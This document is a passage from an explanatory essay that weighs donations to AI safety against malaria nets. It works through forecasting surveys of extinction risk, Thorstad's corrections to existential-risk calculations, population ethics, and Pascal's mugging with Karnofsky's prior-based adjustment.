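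More important for a donor, participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were about extinction. Skeptics can no longer dismiss the experts by citing superforecasters' better records, because superforecasters did not do better than the experts in this tournament. Advocates also can't claim that the more accurate participants agree with them.

The surprise about AI progress has some bearing on P. When the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Without that assumption, the same people had given 0.225%, just below the break-even point. So a donor who trusts superforecasters about the danger of AGI, but thinks they were wrong to doubt that it would come soon, should estimate the cost per life at about $1,250 rather than $5,600. The benchmark results do not weaken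 the objection that AGI would be harmless.

Superforecasters seem to have revised their views on the speed of AI progress since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, so superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on this question.

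### Surveys and their wording

AI Impacts, the group for which Grace wrote her critique, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One question had respondents estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to this question.

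AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median had doubled to 10% while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. About half the respondents gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%.

Like Carlsmith's estimate, these figures include catastrophes that some people survive. A donor who accepts the median of 10% would break even if one in 40 of those catastrophes killed everyone.

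Critics also point to the response rate. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it kept 1,580. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore such aggregate numbers, while Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of the method have led people to underrate it. Non-response can't explain the whole result. Combining three versions of the question gives 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. If every other person on the mailing list would have answered zero, the mean would still be about 1.4%. But this calculation doesn't show whether AI researchers know anything about extinction.

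The answers also depend on the wording. In the latest survey, researchers on the whole gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Doing every task would seem to include doing every occupation, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

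The way the question was asked had a far larger effect in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey of the public. In results that titotal quotes, college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The institute then asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1-in-X", after showing them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. In the worked example, this change raises the cost of saving a life from $625 to $375 million.

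titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of a guess to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen. The lightning example may have pulled the answers down, but percentages may also pull answers up, because people rarely use them for anything below 1%. AI researchers and superforecasters have thought more about the question and may be less easily swayed. Even a small part of the effect would matter, though, since dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by two is enough to put it below the break-even point.

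Newer panels mostly ask about outcomes other than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth step and far short of human extinction.

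The way a result is reported can also change its meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of experts who answer questions about AI repeatedly over several years. The institute asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23%. It first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the wording after titotal criticized it. The average would also be 23% if every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, but then they would all see no chance of a majority choosing it.

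### The case for using numbers anyway

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman defends forecasting against Narayanan and Kapoor. She worked for the forecasting site Metaculus at the time and had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She mainly argues that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and different readers will take that word to mean very different things. A number would at least let them see what they disagree about.

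She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both agree they would be more concerned if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise his estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person thinks it is 80% likely and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

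The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of ending up at 1 in 1,000 already adds 1 in 100,000 to his estimate, which is ten times the 1 in a million he started with. Hickman did not intend the inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had only said "very unlikely".

She also gives a case where numbers were useful. In December 2021 the Metaculus community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. The estimate rose to 45% by late January and jumped to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on February 24. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since wars have many precedents and the question was answered within weeks. Hickman's suggestion to watch who is right about shorter-range AI questions is more relevant, but the tournament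 results published a year later give it little support so far.

Her strongest claim may be that the exact distribution of estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. Forecasters can be scored on their predictions of those events. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasting AI milestones, so the two sides are closer on this than their essay titles suggest.

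### Whether the objection applies to a donor

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is partly about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the release of certain AI models limits the freedom of people who never agreed to the ban, so it owes them a justification. A donor who gives away her own money limits no one's freedom and can act on a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, saying that forecasts may be useful to companies and "other private decision makers". But if the donor's gift pays for lobbying, legislators will still have to justify any law that results.

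The other part of their argument, that the probabilities are unreliable, applies to her as much as to a government. She will waste money if the probability she uses is ten times too high, whether or not she owes anyone an explanation.

But an unreliable estimate may be too low as well as too high. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point, asking how they could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. For governments, they answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That argument doesn't help a donor choosing between two charities, since neither choice restricts anyone.

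The kind of error in the estimate matters a great deal to the donor. Suppose she starts from the superforecasters' 0.38% and thinks it equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. The mean of 3.8% and 0.038% is about 1.9%, so the cost of saving a life falls from $3,300 to about $650. If she instead believes that people consistently overestimate the risk tenfold, the probability is 0.038% and the cost rises to about $33,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons to expect inflated estimates therefore weaken the case for the gift more than their evidence that the estimates are uncertain does.

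Another reader asked what a probability of doom assumes about human efforts to prevent it. People who develop AI try to make it controllable as a normal part of building a product, so it is unclear what a world without safety work would look like. In the formula, P is the risk without the donor's gift but with everyone else's efforts, which is close enough to what forecasters estimate if the gift is small. Including those efforts becomes a problem if readers take a low forecast to mean that safety work is unnecessary. Some tournament participants gave lower risks because they expected the field of AI safety to keep growing, which requires funding.

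A donor may still refuse to name a value for P. But if she compares charities by expected lives saved, her choice implies a limit on P. At the invented value of f, giving to nets makes sense on those terms only if P is below the break-even point, so she needs some reason to think it is, even if she doesn't believe any particular figure. If she will say only that P lies between 0.01% and 10%, the expected cost of saving a life through AI safety work ranges from $125,000 down to $125, and expected value alone can't tell her which charity to choose.

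## How much is lost if humanity ends

The worked example sets V at 8 billion, the number of people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future human lives, and many advocates of AI safety think that loss matters far more than the deaths. If they are right, the case for the gift hardly depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives the best-known calculation. He supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point means lowering it by 10⁻⁸, which saves

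10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

expected lives. So a change in the odds far too small for anyone to detect would be worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he gets at least 10⁵² lives. He writes that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, though his numbers multiply out to 10³⁰.

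With 8 billion lives at stake, the gift matches GiveWell only if P × f is at least 1 in 40,000. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, P × f needs to be only 1 in 50 billion, and a donor could be wrong about P × f by a factor of a million without changing her decision.

### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that such estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. He thinks they treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in all future risk, ignore background risk (the chance that something else ends humanity, now or later), and assume the largest population the future could support. He accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy people is good and that expected value is the right guide to decisions.

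The working-paper version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), starts with Bostrom's billion years, or 10 million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in each century, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. This probability reaches even 10⁻⁸ only if r is below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The risk would have to fall about 100,000-fold and stay that low.

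Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk is really an enormous one. That is a little unfair, because the gift doesn't have to make all the later centuries safe. If they were going to be safe anyway, getting humanity through this century would preserve all 10¹⁶ lives. But Bostrom assumes in his calculation that they will be safe, and he doesn't say how probable this is.

The table shows how many future lives Thorstad expects if the risk is the same in every century. The estimates other than Bostrom's come from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill.

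| Where people live | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁴ | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, reducing this century's risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save about 40 expected future lives instead of 100 million. The same reduction would save 80 expected lives among people alive now.

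The figures for space remain vast only because the calculation spreads the settlers evenly over time, as if they had already filled the galaxy. Thorstad assumes this as a concession to the other side. With a 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty, so it would probably die out long before it settled the Milky Way.

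Background risk also changes the price of preventing one particular danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 what society would gain by spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their models puts the biological risk at 0.005% to 0.014% per century, which gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this with a constant total risk from all causes:

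| What the spending does | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts biological risk in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Cuts biological risk in this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

He thinks the lower row is more realistic, since people today have little control over risks a thousand centuries from now. GiveWell's best programs save a year of life for roughly $100, so they are much more cost-effective than biosecurity in that row.

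Thorstad's last correction is to the number of people who will be born. Women now have about 2.3 children each, compared with more than 5 in 1965, and a population shrinks when the figure stays below about 2. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. MacAskill estimates 5 × 10¹⁶ future people if the Earth stays full for 500 million years.

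Some people expect the decline to reverse because some groups still have many children, or because technology will make parenthood easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling fast in those groups too, and that their descendants may not want large families. Washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline. These are fair reasons to doubt a rebound in the next century or two, but nobody can predict how many children people will want thousands of years from now.

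Population growth matters even for a species that settles other stars. In a model by Tarsney, settlers set out in a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. A project that lowers the risk of extinction in the next thousand years beats ordinary global health spending if the risk after that is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend a thousand years filling each planet before they move on, because migrants usually wait until a place is crowded. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century. He leaves out digital minds, which might multiply much faster if someone programmed them to value expansion.

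### Why a high standing risk makes rescue worth less

Thorstad gives the general argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Let each century of human life be worth v, and let r be the chance that humanity dies out in any given century. Humanity reaches the next century with probability 1 − r, the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of all later centuries is therefore

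v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = **v(1 − r) / r**

This is 4v if r is 20%, and 999v if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Once humanity is through it, the expected value of everything afterwards is v / r. The gain is

(f × r) × (v / r) = **f × v**

and r has dropped out. Halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%, namely half a century of human life. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity can expect less of a future afterwards. Even eliminating this century's risk completely gains only one v.

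For a gift to AI safety, P is only the part of r that comes from AI, so the gain is P × f × v / r. V is therefore v / r plus the people now alive. With 10 billion lives in a century and a 20% risk, v / r is 50 billion, which is far below 10¹⁶ but still six times the present population. If P is 10% and f is 1%, the $1 billion saves 50 million expected future lives as well as 8 million present ones. So a donor who already accepts the invented f and a P of 10% has no reason to switch to nets because of Thorstad's argument.

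Thorstad shows that a high risk in every century weakens the case for preventing any one catastrophe. Both sides tend to assume the opposite, so advocates stress how dangerous the world is and skeptics play the danger down. The argument applies only to risk that persists from century to century. A high risk from AI this century strengthens the case if later centuries are safe.

Thorstad also tries several changes to the model. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times this one, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v / r. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains half of v if the risk is 20%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5v at a 20% risk but about 50,000v at 0.2%. Assuming growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk much more when the risk is already low. Without growth, cutting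 the risk by a tenth in every century gains only five-ninths of v if the risk is 20%.

### The time of perils

Advocates can escape this result if the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought civilizations either learn to control their most dangerous technologies or destroy themselves. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

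Suppose the danger lasts for N centuries, including this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

where S is the value of the safe period. The part before the plus sign is always less than v. In the other part, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones. The table gives Thorstad's results for a tenth off a 20% risk.

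| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain is large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very small, and Thorstad doubts that both will happen. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but would offer little protection against an AI that had already taken over the Earth. Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk.

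Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rational society would spend a growing share of its income on safety until the risk approached zero. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although countries tend to underfund things that benefit the whole world, such as safety from extinction.

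*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) claims only that the arguments *not* involving AI are too weak. It doesn't address the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority control every other risk. This gap is significant for deciding whether to fund AI safety, because an AI able to kill everyone might also be able to protect everyone, if people could get it to do so. A reader who shares Thorstad's doubts about self-improving AI should think such protection less likely, but should also lower P. An authority with that much power could also become a permanent dictatorship, which itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

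### What a little uncertainty does to the total

A donor doesn't have to believe in the time of perils for it to affect her estimate. If the risk stays at 20% forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to the most favorable case in the table, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%. Her expected gain is then

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v

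or 17 times as much. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 more than doubles the value. To keep the estimate close to 0.1v, a critic must be almost certain that no such period of safety will come.

Several replies to Thorstad make this point. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach near-zero risk and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill it first. Together these make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10⁵² lives. He gives that figure a 0.01% chance of being right and still gets 10⁴⁸ expected lives. He reasons the same way about population: a 1% chance that people will fill the available space lowers the value by only another factor of 100.

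*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the constant risk itself. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving one century, which seems plausible, but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the lower rate, so averaging the two rates first would greatly understate it.

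The post also distinguishes recurring risks from risks that humanity faces only once. Nuclear war could happen in any year that countries have nuclear weapons. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a single transition, after which the danger largely passes, and if such AI is impossible, the danger never existed. The post suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that 5% was a subjective judgment. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell said that academic critics of longtermism don't adequately consider uncertainty about their models. He preferred Tarsney's work because it allows for many possible values of the long-run risk.

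Thorstad does discuss uncertainty, but he draws a different lesson from it. If earlier calculations missed three important factors, later ones are probably missing others, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the result. Perhaps donors can't tell how much reducing the risk is worth. Thorstad also has some answers to Bentham's Bulldog's claim that the expected value of the future is infinite. In *High risk, low reward*, he notes that humanity can reach only a finite region of space, and that philosophers haven't settled how to make decisions involving infinite values.

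The critics of the constant-risk model are right that it can't establish a low expected value by itself. A donor would need to be extraordinarily confident in the model, and the history of one young technological civilization can't justify that confidence. But the critics' own estimate of expected value comes almost entirely from scenarios they consider unlikely, and its size depends on probabilities that nobody can check. Whether a donor should act on small probabilities of enormous value is a separate dispute.

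### People who might never exist

Bostrom also assumes that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. Many people disagree. Under the view philosophers call neutrality, it is good to make people happy, but adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

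Derek Parfit tested such views by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he considered the difference between the two wars far greater, because civilization could have lasted another billion years. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the last 1% adds 80 million deaths.

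Neutrality can lead to a contradiction when people compare possible lives. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better one. If having the child is exactly as good as having no child in both cases, the two lives must be equally good, but one is plainly better. A defender can avoid the contradiction by saying that existence and nonexistence aren't comparable, but that makes it harder to say what a donor should do.

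Someone might instead give possible people a little weight. At a millionth of the usual weight, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives still count as 10 billion, but the 50 billion lives expected under a constant 20% risk count as only 50,000. Thorstad points out that moral objections of this kind become much more effective once the numbers are smaller. A donor can also regret the end of art, science and unfinished human projects without multiplying that loss by the number of unborn people.

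### The case from people now alive

None of these objections applies to an argument that counts only the present generation. Shulman and Thornley make such an argument for the United States government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They think many voters reject the claim that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, and that a government acting on that claim would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on prevention than the government does.

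Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion and assume that it lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is simple:

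1. An American's chance of dying falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 expected lives in a population of 330 million.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

So the package passes the test even if the test gives no weight to unborn people and foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think the package would more likely reduce the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Their evidence for either figure is thin. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

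The government is willing to pay $7 million to save a life, but a donor can save one for about $5,000, so she has to meet a stricter standard. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million expected lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Even a cut of 0.5 points costs $16,000 per life. A policy can therefore be an excellent use of public money and still save fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets.

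AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the package and could be more cost-effective than the rest. To match the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's recommended charities, it would have to save 2 million expected lives. That would require lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate its effect separately.

*High risk, low reward* concedes that some efforts may be worthwhile even if only people alive today count, and that its arguments do little to weaken the case for them. But a donor who relies on that case still has to estimate P and f carefully. The table gives the break-even P for several values of V in the worked example, keeping the invented f of 1%.

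| Lives that count | V | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 0.25% |
| The above, plus 20 to 30 billion future births | 28 to 38 billion | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| People now alive, plus later centuries at a constant 20% risk | 58 billion | 0.03% |
| People now alive, plus later centuries at a constant 1% risk | about 1 trillion | 0.002% |
| Bostrom's lower estimate | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 500 million |

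If only living people count and P is 1%, the gift is four times as effective as nets when f is 1%, but only equally effective if the true f is 0.25%. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives and the same P, the gift would match nets even if f were 1 in 500 million.

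## Small probabilities of enormous losses

A donor who values the future at Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives needs hardly any confidence in AI safety work to choose it over malaria nets. If nets save one life per $5,000, a $1,000 donation saves a fifth of a life on average. For her, giving $1,000 to AI safety would match that if it had a 1 in 5 × 10¹⁶ chance of preventing extinction. Nobody could tell such a chance from zero. Critics suspect that something is wrong with a calculation that justifies acting on it, and they usually explain why with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

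### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should bet on God's existence because the prize is infinite. A common reply is that some other god might reward only atheists, and the infinite rewards on both sides cancel out. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) replaces the infinite stakes with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

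The arrows are a way of writing very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Another arrow makes the number vastly larger but lengthens the threat by only one character. One standard formal version of Occam's razor bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of its shortest description. The probability of the threat then shrinks far more slowly than the number of victims grows, so the expected loss from refusing is enormous. One commenter objected that refusing might just as easily save the victims. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and that with stakes this large even a tiny difference favors paying. Yudkowsky said he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't explain what was wrong with the argument.

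A policy of ignoring all threats would deal with this mugger, as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, but not with one who offers a reward. Bostrom (2009) describes such a mugger in *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal admits to a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. He values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for it, which is an expected 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

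Pascal could have escaped by trusting the mugger less as the promises grew. He does this earlier in the story, when the mugger offers only money. He puts the chance of receiving 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of receiving 20,000 much lower, because he doubts the man has that much. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If a promise ten times as large is always at least ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. But it is hard to see why this should always hold once the mugger claims magic powers. If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, a large enough prize can make up for any probability above zero. A person who maximizes expected value will then act on even the least likely story she has heard, if the promised prize is large enough.

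### Matthews's objection

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended an effective altruism conference at Google for the news site Vox. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reproduces an argument he says he commonly heard there, that even a tiny chance of reducing the risk from AI outweighs global poverty because 10⁵² future people are at stake. Matthews thought the same logic could defend just about anything.

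Matthews also pointed out that the calculation requires impossible precision. Perhaps giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, and so saves 10³⁵ expected lives. Or perhaps the reduction is about fifty orders of magnitude smaller, and the gift saves less than a trillionth of a life. He had no faith that anyone could tell which figure was right.

Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that Matthews's smaller number, which he counted as 10⁻⁶⁶, isn't believable. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The researcher has also just won the lottery for the second time in a row, and the presidential election has ended in a tie between Trump and Sanders. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, so Matthews's figure would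 make the whole story ten times more likely than a donation averting disaster. He added that the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike is far above 10⁻⁶⁶, so anyone who avoids the argument about AI by accepting such a small probability still faces the same argument about asteroids.

This rebuts the particular number but does not fully answer the worry. The effect of a gift is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one, and the difference between two ordinary probabilities can be arbitrarily small, or negative. Matthews's objection is also stronger with less extreme numbers. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a $1,000 gift does as much good as $1,000 spent on nets when it has a 1 in 40 billion chance of preventing extinction. A chance of one in a billion would make the gift a bargain and one in a trillion would make it a waste, and neither figure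 is absurd.

But not knowing the probability doesn't make nets the better choice, because the most generous guess determines the answer, as it does with the mugger. A donor who can't choose between one in a billion and one in a trillion should, on expected value, give to AI safety if she thinks the higher figure has at least a 2.5% chance of being right. With Matthews's original figures, even a one in a million chance that 10⁻¹⁷ is correct yields 10²⁹ expected lives.

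Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says he was "extremely, extremely" obviously wrong in 2015 to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist. He had assumed that computer scientists, insurers and banks would react to a serious danger, and he now thinks they are worse at prediction than he believed. But he doesn't explain how a donor could measure the effect of a $1,000 donation.

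### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticized the way people calculate expected value. He argued that if a rough estimate shows an enormous benefit, much of that benefit is probably error. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate allows for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with one real five-star review is then rated 3.78, and a beer with a hundred is rated 4.88.

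Picking the option that looks best makes the error worse. If ten charities are equally good and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of *e*, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5*e* too high. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution to this "optimizer's curse".

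The adjustment starts from a *prior*, which is what a donor believes about the value of such gifts before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky's prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on zero with standard deviation *s*. The estimate is X, and its error has standard deviation *e*. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out how to combine them. Each figure gets a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the adjusted value is

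(0/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²) = **X × s² / (s² + e²)**

If the estimate is precise, *e* is small and the adjusted value is close to X. If *e* equals *s*, the adjusted value is half of X. Karnofsky thought a mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set *e* equal to X. With *s* at 1, the adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1), which gets smaller as the claim gets larger. The last column below shows this case, and the other two show cases where the error grows more slowly.

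| Claim (X) | Error stays at 1 | Error is √X | Error is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Karnofsky contrasted this with the usual form of caution, which is to assume a 99.99% chance that the whole analysis is wrong. That only divides X by 10,000, which a mugger can offset by adding four zeros. Under Karnofsky's formula, adding zeros makes the mugger's offer worse.

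The formula has strange consequences in the worked example. Let one unit be the good that $5,000 of nets does, and keep *s* at 1. If P is 10%, $5,000 given to AI safety saves 40 expected lives, so X is 40. With an error of 40, the adjusted value is 0.025, and the cost of saving a life rises from $125 to about $200,000. If P is 0.5%, X is 2. With an error of 2, the adjusted value is 0.4, and saving a life costs $12,500. A donor whose estimate of P rose from 0.5% to 10% would therefore value the gift one-sixteenth as much, unless the evidence that changed her mind also made the estimate of X more precise.

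Much of this is due to the normal prior, which gives almost no probability to values far from the center. With *s* at 1, the chance that any gift is truly 40 times as good as nets is about 1 in 10³⁴⁹, far smaller than Matthews's 10⁻⁶⁶. The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but said that a normal prior is the wrong one for the mugger. He noted that even health programs don't fit a normal curve at the top, because some save as much money as they cost and so have no upper limit on their cost-effectiveness.

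Karnofsky also allowed for a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve in orders of magnitude. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of two. A gift claimed to be 100,000 times better than a typical one then has a median estimate of 10 times better, and a gift claimed to be 10 billion times better has a median of 100 times better. The discount is severe, but the larger claim again keeps the higher estimate, so a mugger can still succeed by promising more unless the error also grows with the claim.

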